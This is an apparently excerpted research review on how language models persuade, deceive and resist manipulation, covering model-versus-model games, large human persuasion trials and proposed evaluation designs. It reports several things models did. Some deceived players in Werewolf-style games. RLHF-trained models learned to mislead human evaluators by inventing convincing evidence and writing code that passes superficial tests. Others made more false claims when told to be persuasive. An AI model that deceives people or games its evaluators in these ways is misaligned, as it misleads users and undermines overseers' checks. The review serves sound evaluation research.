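The result is 0 if nothing changed and grows as the two sets of answers differ more. Mistral-Nemo caused the largest average change, about 0.15. Among listeners, Phi-3-mini changed most (about 0.25) and a small DeepSeek model changed least (about 0.04). The table gives Roy's full rankings, where 1 is the most persuasive or the most resistant.

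| Model | Persuading | Resisting |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo | 1 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 3 | 9 |
| Phi-4 | 4 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 7 | 5 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 8 | 4 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 9 | 7 |

The rankings don't show the clear and consistent inverse relation that Roy describes. The rank correlation between persuading and resisting is only −0.22, and with nine models the 95% interval runs from about −0.77 to 0.52. Removing Mistral-Nemo and Phi-3-mini changes the correlation to +0.43. Llama-3.1-8B ranked near the top in both roles, and Qwen1.5-7B ranked near the bottom in both.

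The measure also ignores the direction of a change. On a single yes/no question, a listener gets a score of 0.05 whether its belief moves from 50% to 80% or from 50% to 20%, so a listener that moved away from the argument would count as persuaded. Phi-3-mini changed by a similar amount whichever model had written the paragraph, so its changes may reflect instability more than openness to good arguments.

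Low scores are ambiguous too, because a model can resist persuasion without being vigilant, as a model that ignores all advice does. Qwen1.5-1.8B ranked second in resistance, but when Roy later used it to judge whether replies were biased, it flagged almost none of them. Roy suspects that it was too small to notice subtle bias. It may also have kept its beliefs because it took in little of what it read. And since the persuaders could argue against the propaganda, some of the arguments that listeners resisted were presumably sound.

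### Persuaders differ less than their targets

Roy's models differed more in how easily they were persuaded than in how well they persuaded others. The most persuasive model caused only about 26% more change than the least persuasive, while the most persuadable listener changed about six times as much as the most resistant. *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024) reports the same pattern in discussions of moral dilemmas. Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3.1-8B changed their decisions in almost half of the ambiguous scenarios, while other models mostly kept theirs. The models differed much less as persuaders, and persuasion largely failed when the right choice was clear. The pattern was similar in Robinson and colleagues' puzzle game, where GPT-5 was only somewhat more persuasive than Grok 4 Fast but far more vigilant.

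When models differ little in persuasiveness, any correlation with resistance is weaker, just as the narrow range of baselines weakened the correlation in the October version of *Under the Influence*. In *Persuade Me if You Can*, Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025) scored models as both persuaders and targets, and found that models with similar persuasiveness differed in how well they resisted persuasion. They conclude that susceptibility to persuasion is a separate property that existing safety evaluations do not capture.

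In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2025), four models tried to convince one another of false facts, such as that the writer Eugen Roth had worked in Paris (he worked in Munich). Falcon-3-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B were the best persuaders and about equally successful overall, but Qwen resisted persuasion much better than Falcon. GPT-4o resisted best. Even the best persuaders struggled to succeed more than half the time, and their success fell when the researchers reworded the question, so some listeners may have learned to repeat a phrase without believing it.

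In Sakhawat, Anonta and Fahim's *AREG*, one model tries to get money out of another over several turns of negotiation. The rank correlation between doing this well and defending well against it was 0.33. *AREG* calls the two abilities dissociated, but 0.33 is about as strong as the links between capability and resistance in the previous section. A correlation of this size would need about 36 models to be statistically significant. The findings on tactics are better evidence that the two roles demand different skills. Asking for money in small steps worked better than a single request, while the best defence was to ask for verification. A model could easily be good at one and not the other.

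### How ratings from wins work

In the video game Among Us, a few Impostors hide among a majority of Crewmates. The Impostors try to eliminate the Crewmates, who do tasks around a map and hold meetings to vote out suspects. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, turned this into a test for language models, with separate ratings for deceiving and detecting. The deception rating uses Elo, a system best known from chess. In its standard form, a player A with rating R_A who meets a player B with rating R_B has an expected score of

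E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After the game, the system compares this with the actual score S, which is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss:

new R_A = R_A + K(S − E)

The constant K sets how far one game can move a rating. Suppose K is 32 and a deceiver rated 1500 meets a detector rated 1700. The deceiver's expected score is 0.24, so its rating rises by about 24 points if it wins and falls by about 8 if it loses. Over many games, the ratings settle at the values that best predict the results.

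Elo predicts results from the differences between ratings, so a rating is meaningful only relative to the opponents that produced it. If every detector in the pool improved by the same amount, their ratings relative to one another would not change. Elo corrects for the strength of a player's opponents, but only if one number per player is enough to predict who beats whom. It wasn't enough in Ju and colleagues' experiments, where Falcon was the best persuader against the listeners that were easiest to persuade, but Qwen was better against GPT-4o and Llama. Their ranking in a tournament would therefore depend on how easily the listeners in it were persuaded. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) also found no stable ranking of persuaders across settings.

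Golechha and Garriga-Alonso evaluated 18 models and, in a post introducing *Among Us*, suggest that frontier models win more because they are better at deceiving, not because they are better at detecting deception. If so, the two abilities do not rise together as models improve. But wins measure detection only indirectly. Under the rules in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Crewmates can win by completing all their tasks without identifying an Impostor, so models that win about as often as each other when playing Crewmates could still differ a good deal in how well they detect lies.

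### Deceiving and detecting, statement by statement

Researchers can avoid this problem by scoring what players say and whom they accuse. *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana et al., 2025) did this in Werewolf, a game in which two Werewolves hide among six other players. After each statement, the speaker privately recorded whether it was deceptive, and the other players judged whether it was. The test was designed to measure deceiving and detecting separately, but the paper doesn't name the models that played and pools the results for all players. The results therefore can't show whether a model that is good at deceiving is also good at detecting deception.

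Werewolves won 70 of 100 games and the villagers' side only 10, which fits the researchers' view that models deceive better than they detect. However, the rules may also favour Werewolves, and the detection figures are hard to interpret. Speakers labelled 69% of all statements deceptive, including 107 of 150 by ordinary Villagers, who have no secret role to hide. A player who called every statement deceptive would have been right 69% of the time, whereas the models' overall accuracy was 52%. When the models called a statement deceptive, they were right 71–73% of the time, which is barely above 69%. The labels are also in doubt, since the abstract says 31% of Werewolf turns were deceptive, whereas a table counts 56 deceptive statements out of 74.

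*LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) offers the best evidence that the two abilities go together. Twelve models played more than 1,000 five-player games. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and eight open models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemma and Llama families. Before each mission, every player secretly chose to be a Cooperator, who helps the mission, or a Defector, who sabotages it. The researchers gave the same game ten different settings, including a hospital, an insurance company and a fantasy quest.

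Each of the twelve models received one score for how accurately it accused Defectors and another for how often it beat the Cooperators when it was a Defector. The second score ranged from about 20% to 45% and tended to rise with the first. Olson and colleagues plot this relation but don't give a correlation coefficient. Claude was the best deceiver, but Gemini was the best accuser.

General competence at the game could explain much of the link. A model that understands the rules better will both hide and accuse better, whether or not the two tasks draw on a shared skill for deception. The researchers found that models with 20 billion parameters or fewer struggled to play at all, and some announced that they were Defectors. The design also strengthens the link slightly, because no model plays against itself, so the best accusers face weaker accusers when they defect.

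The scores also depend on how many of the other players defect. A correct accusation earns 4 points if one of the other four players is a Defector, but only 2 points if two of them are. Gemini chose to defect in about 80% of missions and Claude in 5%. Since Gemini never played with another copy of itself, the published rates imply that it faced about 0.9 Defectors on average, while Claude faced about 1.2. Gemini may therefore have had more chances to make the most valuable accusations.

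Olson and colleagues also rated the models with TrueSkill, which works for games with more than two sides. It represents each player's skill as a bell curve that starts with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 25/3. After each game, it shifts the means according to the players' final order and narrows the curves as evidence accumulates. Claude came first with 33.7. Gemini was the best accuser but came second to last with 21.8, so a model can be strong in one role and still have a low overall rating based on wins.

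Wright, Berry and Bird found that people who lie well also tend to be good at detecting lies. This link did not seem to depend on IQ or emotional intelligence, which makes a specific skill for deception more plausible. Olson and colleagues did not adjust for how well each model plays or reasons, so the same pattern in models is weaker evidence for such a skill.

### Unable or unwilling to mislead?

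A simple formula separates a model's willingness to mislead from its skill at it. If w is the share of occasions on which a model tries to mislead and s is its success rate when it tries, then its overall success rate is

ws

In Heitkoetter and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5's w was 0.842. The differences are far larger in *LieCraft*. Claude succeeded in nearly half of the missions it chose to sabotage, but it defected so rarely that these successes made up only about 2% of all its missions. Gemini defected so often that even a 20% success rate when defecting would mean successful sabotage in 16% of all its missions. Measuring successful sabotage over all missions would therefore make Claude, the best deceiver, look like one of the least deceptive models.

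Measuring s alone does not fully solve the problem, because a model that seldom deceives may do so only in certain settings. More than 90% of Claude's defections took place in two of the ten settings, the fantasy quest and a crime story that reverses the usual moral roles. It almost never defected in the hospital and insurance settings. Its high score therefore shows that it deceives well in what may look like harmless play or a good cause, but gives little evidence of how well it would deceive patients or customers.

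A model can also agree to persuade but argue badly on purpose. Heitkoetter and colleagues removed open refusals but did not judge the quality of the remaining explanations, so they would have counted such a model as a poor persuader. Ju and colleagues attribute Llama's weak persuasion to its cautious safety training. Models can evidently persuade better than they do when simply asked. When Ju and colleagues told Llama to present a claim as scarce information, its success at persuading another copy of itself rose by 15%. They also trained three of the models on 3,000 examples to choose better techniques, which made them more persuasive without noticeably changing their general capabilities.

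Olson and colleagues tried to make open models more willing to deceive directly, by altering their weights to suppress refusals. The altered Gemma and DeepSeek models defected much more often but were worse at achieving their goals. At least in these models, suppressing refusals did not reveal a greater ability to deceive, though the alteration itself may have made them play worse.

Resistance also depends partly on disposition. Heitkoetter and colleagues shifted the internal states of two Llama-2 models towards or away from sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. When given no misleading explanation, the 13-billion-parameter model then called right answers correct 93% of the time when shifted in one direction and 8% when shifted in the other. The shift changed which verdict the model tended to give, but did not clearly make it harder to deceive.

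Safety training could also produce an inverse relation between persuading and resisting persuasion, even if the two abilities don't trade off. If a developer trains a model both to reject falsehoods and not to spread them, the model will score high on resistance and low on persuasiveness. Roy's design reduces this risk, because a model unwilling to repeat propaganda could argue against it and still earn a high score. Heitkoetter and colleagues' design increases the risk, because they told the deceiver in its prompt that the false claim it was to defend "has already been proven". A model that recognized this was untrue and declined to argue for the claim would have lost points as a persuader because it had resisted being misled.

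## Do more capable models persuade people better?

In contests between models, some of the apparent persuasion came from weak listeners that were guessing. People, however, often have opinions on political questions, and researchers have run large randomised trials to measure how far a language model can shift them. Larger models persuade people somewhat better, but how developers train and instruct a model matters at least as much as its size. Some of this training makes a model more convincing without making it more accurate.

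### Single messages from small and large models

In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 models write 720 messages on ten American policy issues. They randomly assigned 25,982 adults in the United States to read a message by a model, a message by a human researcher, or no message (the control group), and then asked how far they agreed with a position on one of the issues. Because assignment was random, the difference in average agreement between readers and the control group measures how much the messages changed people's views. The researchers also gave the open models the same training in following instructions, so that differences in this last stage of training would not be mistaken for effects of size.

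In a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, a message from a model of average size raised agreement by 5.77 percentage points. Each one-unit increase in the natural log of the parameter count added 1.26 points, so a tenfold increase in parameters added about 2.9. The study describes the leading models of the time as "barely more persuasive" than models a tenth of their size. Its fitted line doesn't really support this description, because 2.9 points is about half the average effect. Direct comparisons support it better, since neither Claude 3 Opus nor GPT-4 Turbo was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which has only about 7 billion parameters.

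Much of the larger models' advantage seems to come from doing what the researchers asked. The researchers scored the messages on length, vocabulary, readability, moral and emotional language, and task completion, which meant writing coherently, keeping to the topic and arguing for the assigned side. Only task completion reliably predicted persuasion, and models that scored 2 or less out of 3 on it had no estimated effect on readers. After the researchers adjusted for task completion, the effect of model size shrank towards zero and was no longer significant. They hadn't planned this analysis before the trial, and it may have missed a small effect of size.

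On this evidence, persuasiveness depends on capability up to a threshold. A model that can't write a coherent argument for the side it is given won't persuade anyone. The leading models of 2024 already scored perfectly on task completion, so greater capability could not make them more persuasive by improving it. Greater capability might still help a model answer objections, but someone reading a single message can't raise any.

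### Conversations with nineteen models

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion in two-way conversations. Its three experiments covered 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model instructed to argue for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. GPT-4o shifted agreement 41% more in conversation than with a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 shifted it 52% more.

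To isolate the effect of scale, the researchers took open models of very different sizes and trained them all for conversation on the same 100,000 examples. They measured scale by compute, the number of calculations used in a model's initial training. Ten times as much compute raised persuasion by 1.83 points among these models (95% interval 1.42 to 2.25) and by 1.59 points across all the models, including commercial ones. But the open models still differ in more than scale. They come from two families, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3, and the two that took the most compute are both Llama models, so some of the gain could come from better training data. Compute is also only a rough stand-in for general capability, which the researchers did not measure separately.

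Among models whose developers did the final training, the gain per tenfold increase was only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.76 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.51) and Grok 3 (9.05), which are probably much larger.

The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored only 8.62 points, and it was 3.50 points less persuasive than the March version when one experiment compared them directly. The researchers assume that the two versions are the same size and differ only in post-training, the training that follows the initial stage. If so, the change in post-training added as much persuasiveness as about 160 times the compute would be expected to add, at 1.59 points per tenfold increase. This comparison is less controlled than the one between open models because OpenAI does not disclose what it changed.

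### What training and instructions add

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried two methods of making models more persuasive. In the first, they trained two Llama models, with 8 and 405 billion parameters, to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. In the second, they used a reward model, a separate model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model generated at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model selected the one to send. The researchers tested each Llama model with neither method, each method alone, and both, so they could estimate each method's effect separately.

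Imitation made no clear difference to persuasion, but the reward model added 2.32 points. The smaller Llama model went from about 6 points to about 9 with the reward model, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. However, the reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o. The small model wrote every reply that people read, but it needed a more capable model to pick out the persuasive ones. The reward model added only 0.63 points on average for commercial models, whose replies may have been less varied.

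The clearest evidence that persuasiveness can change while capability stays fixed comes from giving the same model different instructions. The researchers randomly assigned one of eight persuasion strategies to each conversation. Models told to present facts and evidence moved people by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's views before arguing both worked worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive. Giving the model information about the person, such as age, politics and initial opinion, added only 0.43 points.

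The table compares these changes and adds their effect on accuracy, the share of a model's factual claims that were true.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the compute, same post-training | +1.83 | Higher |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Reward model picks the replies | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Newer GPT-4o instead of older | +3.50 | −12.53 |
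| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.29 | Lower |

### More claims, and more false ones

To measure accuracy, Hackenburg and colleagues had one model extract 466,769 factual claims from the conversations and another check them with a web search. On a sample of messages, the accuracy ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers (r = 0.84). Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate.

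Models were more persuasive when they made more claims, with each additional claim associated with a gain of about 0.30 points across the eight strategies. When instructed to use facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. But only 62% of its claims were accurate under that instruction, compared with 78% under the others.

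When the researchers told the larger Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not persuade people any better, so the false claims probably weren't what persuaded people. A model may make false claims because it has to produce many supporting facts and runs out of true ones.

Training the Llama models by imitation made them more accurate but not clearly more persuasive. Training them with the reward model increased their persuasiveness and reduced their accuracy. Neuropsychologists look for this kind of crossover. Differing amounts of one general ability can't explain it, but a difference in willingness to make doubtful claims might, since a model can make a claim even when it contains information that casts doubt on it. The results therefore show that persuasiveness and accuracy can move in opposite directions, but not that either method changed how much information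 the models contained.

### Against champion debaters

In 2024, no model wrote significantly more persuasive messages than the human researchers did. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared leading models in conversation with much stronger human persuaders. Its four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a model. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues, done about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000.

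The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, compared with 4.7 for members of the public, but the models moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They still moved people 4.1 points less than the models did. For professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations, the gap was 5.9 points.

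In the last experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 also raised more money than canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children. Each asked people to give the charity part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

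These trials compare models with people, so they can't show how persuasiveness changes as models become more capable, but they help explain the models' advantage. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models and the coached debaters did equally well (difference 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The researchers limited length and speed together, so the experiment doesn't show which matters more.

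Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the advantage mainly to the number of claims, which fell from about 37 per conversation to 12 under the limits. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, this number predicted persuasion very well (R² = 0.89). But it doesn't explain why the limited models and the coached debaters tied. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of about 4.6. The limited models made more than twice as many claims but persuaded no better, so the debaters' claims must have been more persuasive on average, or the debaters must have persuaded people in other ways.

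Part of the models' lead over people therefore comes from their writing speed, which has little to do with solving hard problems, since weak models can also write quickly. Filling long replies with relevant claims does take knowledge, and even at human speed the models matched some of the best debaters in the world. But a test of reasoning would not measure how much persuasiveness a model gains from writing more.

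### Persuading without working out what the listener knows

Sperber and colleagues' account of vigilance suggests that persuaders depend on mindreading, also called theory of mind. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether OpenAI's o3 persuades this way. Planning theory of mind means using theory of mind to decide what to say.

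In their game, a persuader wants a listener to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as public trust in AI, and the listener initially knows five of the nine effects. The listener will choose the persuader's proposal after learning two particular facts, but will choose a different one after learning everything. Suppose the persuader wants A, while the listener favours C and likes both safety and fast development. The persuader should reveal that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety, but keep quiet about the advantages of B. In some games the persuader could see what the listener knew and valued, while in others the persuader had to ask.

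In the first experiment, the listener was a computer program that always chose the best proposal for its assigned values, given the information it had. It answered questions truthfully but gave no other information. In the second experiment, people acted as the listener, using assigned values, and in the third they used their own. The table shows how often the persuader succeeded.

| Listener | o3, had to ask | o3, could see | Human, had to ask | Human, could see |
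|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

When o3 had to find out the program's knowledge and values, it persuaded the program no more often than the 10% the researchers estimated for random disclosure. Yet under the same conditions it persuaded people about half the time. In the second experiment, it asked people an average of only 0.4 questions per game when their knowledge and values were hidden, and disclosed more than twice as many facts as human persuaders did. Moore and colleagues calculated that its disclosures in those games would have convinced the program only 2% of the time.

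People were easier to persuade than the program, partly because they cooperated. They could volunteer what they cared about, and when two proposals seemed equally good they could accept the one the persuader wanted, whereas the program stuck to its first choice. Human persuaders benefited from this cooperation too. What they disclosed to other people in the same condition would also have convinced the program only 2% of the time, although human persuaders who actually faced the program convinced it 29% of the time. They could plan around what a listener knew, but rarely needed to with another person.

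The researchers caution that o3 may have failed against the program because it struggled with long plans or with a partner that revealed little, rather than because it didn't understand minds. The samples were also small. The researchers excluded more than half of the games in both experiments with people, mostly because the listener's first choice didn't fit the listener's values, and the 94% in the table comes from 18 games. When the persuader had to ask, o3's lead over human persuaders was not significant in either experiment. The finding that o3 persuaded people far more often than chance is much more secure, and it shows that a model can score low on this test of mindreading and still persuade people.

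### Training that rewards approval

Training can also make a model more convincing when nobody intends it to. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards answers that people like, and people may like a wrong answer because it looks right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether such training improves a model's answers or only their appearance.

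The researchers trained two models with 7 billion parameters each, one to answer questions about long passages and defend its answers, and the other to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on general preferences from users of a public chatbot site and one on people's judgments of similar arguments. For the programs, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded the model when its programs passed the two simplest tests. A pilot study had found that people checked programs with simple tests. Evaluators then judged 250 outputs per model without knowing which version had produced them. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

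| Training | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely made the models more accurate. The researchers compared how often evaluators accepted wrong outputs using only tasks that a model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in task difficulty can't explain the rise in acceptance. Evaluators also put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's outputs. They used the full three minutes on questions for both versions, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

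The trained models had learned to make their errors hard to find. The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after training, but after training the inventions were more convincing and its arguments no longer contradicted themselves. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often. The problem was therefore what the training rewarded, not reinforcement learning itself.

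Evaluators might have caught more of the errors with more time, and the models were small even for 2024. But the result resembles the change between the two versions of GPT-4o. The newer version was more persuasive and less accurate, though people outside OpenAI can't tell whether the cause was the same. Robinson and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback also makes models too ready to accept what they are told. If they are right, the same training could make a model more persuasive and easier to mislead, with little change in how well it does its tasks.

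### When the listener is a model

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to argue for claims taken from online debates and similar sources. They rewarded it when another model, Llama-3.1-8B, moved towards its side. After training, the average shift it produced over three rounds of messages rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points on a seven-point scale of agreement. This was close to the 0.44 points for Llama-3.3-70B, which is more than twenty times as large but had no such training. DeepSeek-R1 reached 1.27 points, also without this training, so reinforcement learning did not make up for the whole difference in capability.

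Some of the improvement carried over to listeners not used in training. The small model's gain rose from 1.34 to as much as 1.67 against Mistral-7B, and from 0.80 to 0.87 against Qwen2.5-7B. But the choice of listener made a much larger difference than the training. Even before training, the small model moved Mistral-7B further than DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama-3.1-8B. We therefore can't tell from a persuader's score against one model how it would do against another, let alone against a person.

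Cheng and You had 45 people review 149 of the conversations, and the reviewers judged the listener's changes of opinion to be broadly reasonable. That does not show that the reviewers would have changed their own minds. Cheng and You also cite Durmus and colleagues (2024), who found that models' ratings of how persuasive an argument was did not match human judgments well.

Some findings hold for both kinds of listener. Larger models tended to persuade better in Cheng and You's experiments too, though Llama-3.3-70B scored only slightly higher than the untrained Llama-3.1-8B (0.44 against 0.42). Training also made models more persuasive to both. But when Heitkoetter and colleagues had models mislead one another about exam answers, the more capable models did worse, at least partly because they refused more often. In the puzzle game, DeepSeek R1 persuaded unwarned models almost as well as GPT-5,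 although it was much worse at solving the puzzles.

The listeners in these studies also had different ways of checking what they heard. Someone discussing politics for a few minutes can't verify 37 claims, and in the 2026 trials, how much people thought their partner had made things up barely correlated with how many of the claims were false (r = 0.05). A model solving a puzzle, however, can work out where each suggested move leads before accepting it. Making many claims, which gave models much of their advantage with people, may therefore be much less persuasive to a listener that can test them.

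## How to test the three abilities separately

Task performance only loosely predicts persuasiveness and vigilance, so an evaluator has to measure all three. Robinson and colleagues have come closest to doing this, but in their February study they warned only the models with malicious advisors, and in their October study a single model wrote all the advice. A full test would have the same models both give and receive advice on the same tasks, and would include good and bad advice, each with and without a warning.

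### Measuring the baseline

The evaluator starts by having every acting model attempt every task several times without advice. One attempt isn't enough, because a model can solve a puzzle on one run and fail it on the next. But adding tasks helps more than adding attempts. With k tasks and r attempts at each, the standard error (SE) of a model's average score is given by

SE² = σ_b²/k + σ_w²/(kr)

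where σ_b² is the variance of the model's success rate from task to task, and σ_w² is the chance variance between attempts at the same task. Suppose a model solves 60% of its tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 30 points between tasks. With 10 tasks and 30 attempts at each, the standard error is 9.7 points. With 100 tasks and 3 attempts at each, which also makes 300 attempts, it is only 3.7 points. The October experiment had 24 tasks.

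All the other conditions should use the same tasks. A hard task then lowers the score in every condition, and much of its effect cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from another.

The best tasks are ones a model solves some of the time, since a model that always succeeds can't gain from good advice and one that never succeeds can't lose from bad advice. Tasks that a model always solves are still useful for testing the effect of bad advice. If a model solves a puzzle ten times out of ten alone but fails it with a malicious advisor, we can rule out that the puzzle was too hard for it.

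Running the tasks with a message that recommends nothing is also useful, since any extra text may distract a model. Kanaan and colleagues used an unrelated text of the same length for this.

### Good and bad advice, with and without a warning

Next, the acting model does the tasks with benevolent and with malicious advice, each with and without a warning. The two kinds of advice should differ only in their aim. In the October experiment, only the malicious advisor's prompt described the advisor as persuasive. If that word made GPT-5 argue more forcefully, the malicious advice differed from the benevolent advice in strength as well as aim.

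The evaluator should record whether the model followed each suggestion as well as whether it solved the task. A model that turns down a scam may still pick another bad offer, and its failure would then look like gullibility. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise, turns the shares of good and bad suggestions that a model follows into two numbers:

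d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of good suggestions the model follows, and F is the share of bad ones it follows. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A higher d′ means the model distinguishes good suggestions from bad ones more reliably. A higher c means it has a stronger bias against following suggestions, whether good or bad.

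Suppose a model follows 95% of good suggestions and 70% of bad ones without a warning, but 75% and 30% with one. Its d′ hardly changes, from 1.12 to 1.20, while its c rises from −1.08 to −0.08. The warning more than halves the share of bad suggestions the model follows, almost entirely by making it more reluctant to follow any suggestion. In the terms used earlier, the warning changes the model's disposition rather than its ability. The formulas assume that the model's impressions of good and bad advice form bell curves of equal width, and they don't work if it follows all suggestions or none.

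If one advisor sends several messages in a row, a model may also infer from the early ones what the rest will be like. The evaluator can mix benevolent and malicious advisors at random and vary the proportion of malicious ones to test whether the model adjusts its trust accordingly.

### Varying the advisors

To measure persuasiveness, the evaluator needs many advisors, ideally with each one paired with every acting model. She can then split the results into parts:

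y_ij = m + a_i + s_j + e_ij

Here y_ij is how far advisor i moves acting model j away from its baseline, m is the average over all pairs, a_i is the advisor's persuasiveness compared with other advisors, s_j is how easily the acting model moves compared with other acting models, and e_ij is the remainder. If the remainders are larger than chance would produce, no single ranking of advisors holds for every acting model. Ju and colleagues' results suggest this will happen.

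Such a grid soon requires many runs. Ten models in both roles make 100 pairs, so 40 tasks, four conditions and three attempts at each would take 48,000 runs. Giving each pair a random selection of the tasks would reduce that number.

Every advisor should receive the solution, as GPT-5 did in October. An advisor that can't solve a puzzle doesn't know which moves lead to the goal or away from it, so without the solution its persuasiveness score would partly measure its task performance. All advisors should also pursue the same kind of goal, because promoting one particular wrong answer differs from arguing against the right one.

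In the October experiment, GPT-5 wrote new advice at every step for every acting model, so two models could face different arguments at the same decision. Showing every acting model the same saved messages would make the comparison fairer. But saved messages can't be adapted to objections, so the evaluator also needs live conversations to measure how well a model persuades over several turns. Measuring how well it persuades people requires a randomised trial with people, because success at persuading one listener is a poor guide to success with another.

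### Judgements, refusals and kinds of failure

The evaluator should also ask the acting models what they think of each suggestion, but in separate runs, because the question itself makes models more careful. With several ratings and several decisions for each bad suggestion, she can sort the results as follows:

| | Usually followed | Usually rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Rated harmful | Deferred to the advisor, or didn't consider the advice | Resisted for the right reason |
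| Rated helpful | Misjudged the advice | Rejected it for some other reason |

Comparing average ratings can't separate these cases, so half of the ratings should come from runs where the model sees the advisor's argument and half from runs where it sees only the recommended action. If a model rates a bad action as harmful without the argument but not with it, the argument has persuaded it.

Evaluators should count refusals separately, for advisors as well as acting models. Suppose that in 100 attempts with malicious advice a model solves 40 tasks, fails 40 and refuses 20. Its success rate is 40% if refusals count as failures and 50% if they are left out. Both figures are correct, but the first includes refusals that don't show whether the model would have believed the advisor, such as a refusal to download pirated software. The second can be too high, because models may refuse mainly the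 tasks on which they would have done badly. Publishing all three counts lets readers calculate either rate.

The evaluator should also report harmful outcomes separately from other failures. In Web Navigation, the acting model's prompt called installing a virus and running out of moves "equally negative outcomes", so a cautious model could score no better than a reckless one.

### Why the choice of score matters

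Let B be the share of tasks a model solves alone, M the share it solves with malicious advice and G the share it solves with benevolent advice. The raw drop is B − M, and the relative drop is (B − M)/B. A simple two-sided score, which like the vigilance score in the February version runs from −1 to 1, subtracts the relative drop from the share of the possible improvement that good advice brings about:

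V = (G − B)/(1 − B) − (B − M)/B

The following models are invented.

| Model | Alone | Malicious advice | Benevolent advice | Raw drop | Relative drop | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 54% | 62% | 6 points | 10% | −0.05 |
| B | 60% | 45% | 92% | 15 points | 25% | 0.55 |
| Ignores all advice | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 0% | 0 |
| C | 30% | 20% | 65% | 10 points | 33% | 0.17 |

Models A and B perform the task equally well alone. Model A looks safer on both measures of loss, but good advice barely helps it. If half the advice were bad, A would solve 58% of the tasks and B 68.5%. Model A would do better than B only if more than about 77% of the advice were malicious, and at that level ignoring all advice would be even better.

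The model that ignores all advice scores perfectly on both measures of loss. Its V is 0, the same score a model would get if it followed every suggestion, succeeded whenever the advice was good and failed whenever it was bad.

Raw and relative drops rank two models with equal baselines the same way, because both raw drops are divided by the same number. The rankings can differ when the baselines differ, as with Model C, which loses fewer points than Model B but a larger share of its original score.

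Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8 come close to this example. They had equal baselines in October, and malicious advice hurt Claude's performance slightly less. But Qwen gained far more from good advice, so its V is 0.40 and Claude's is −0.46.

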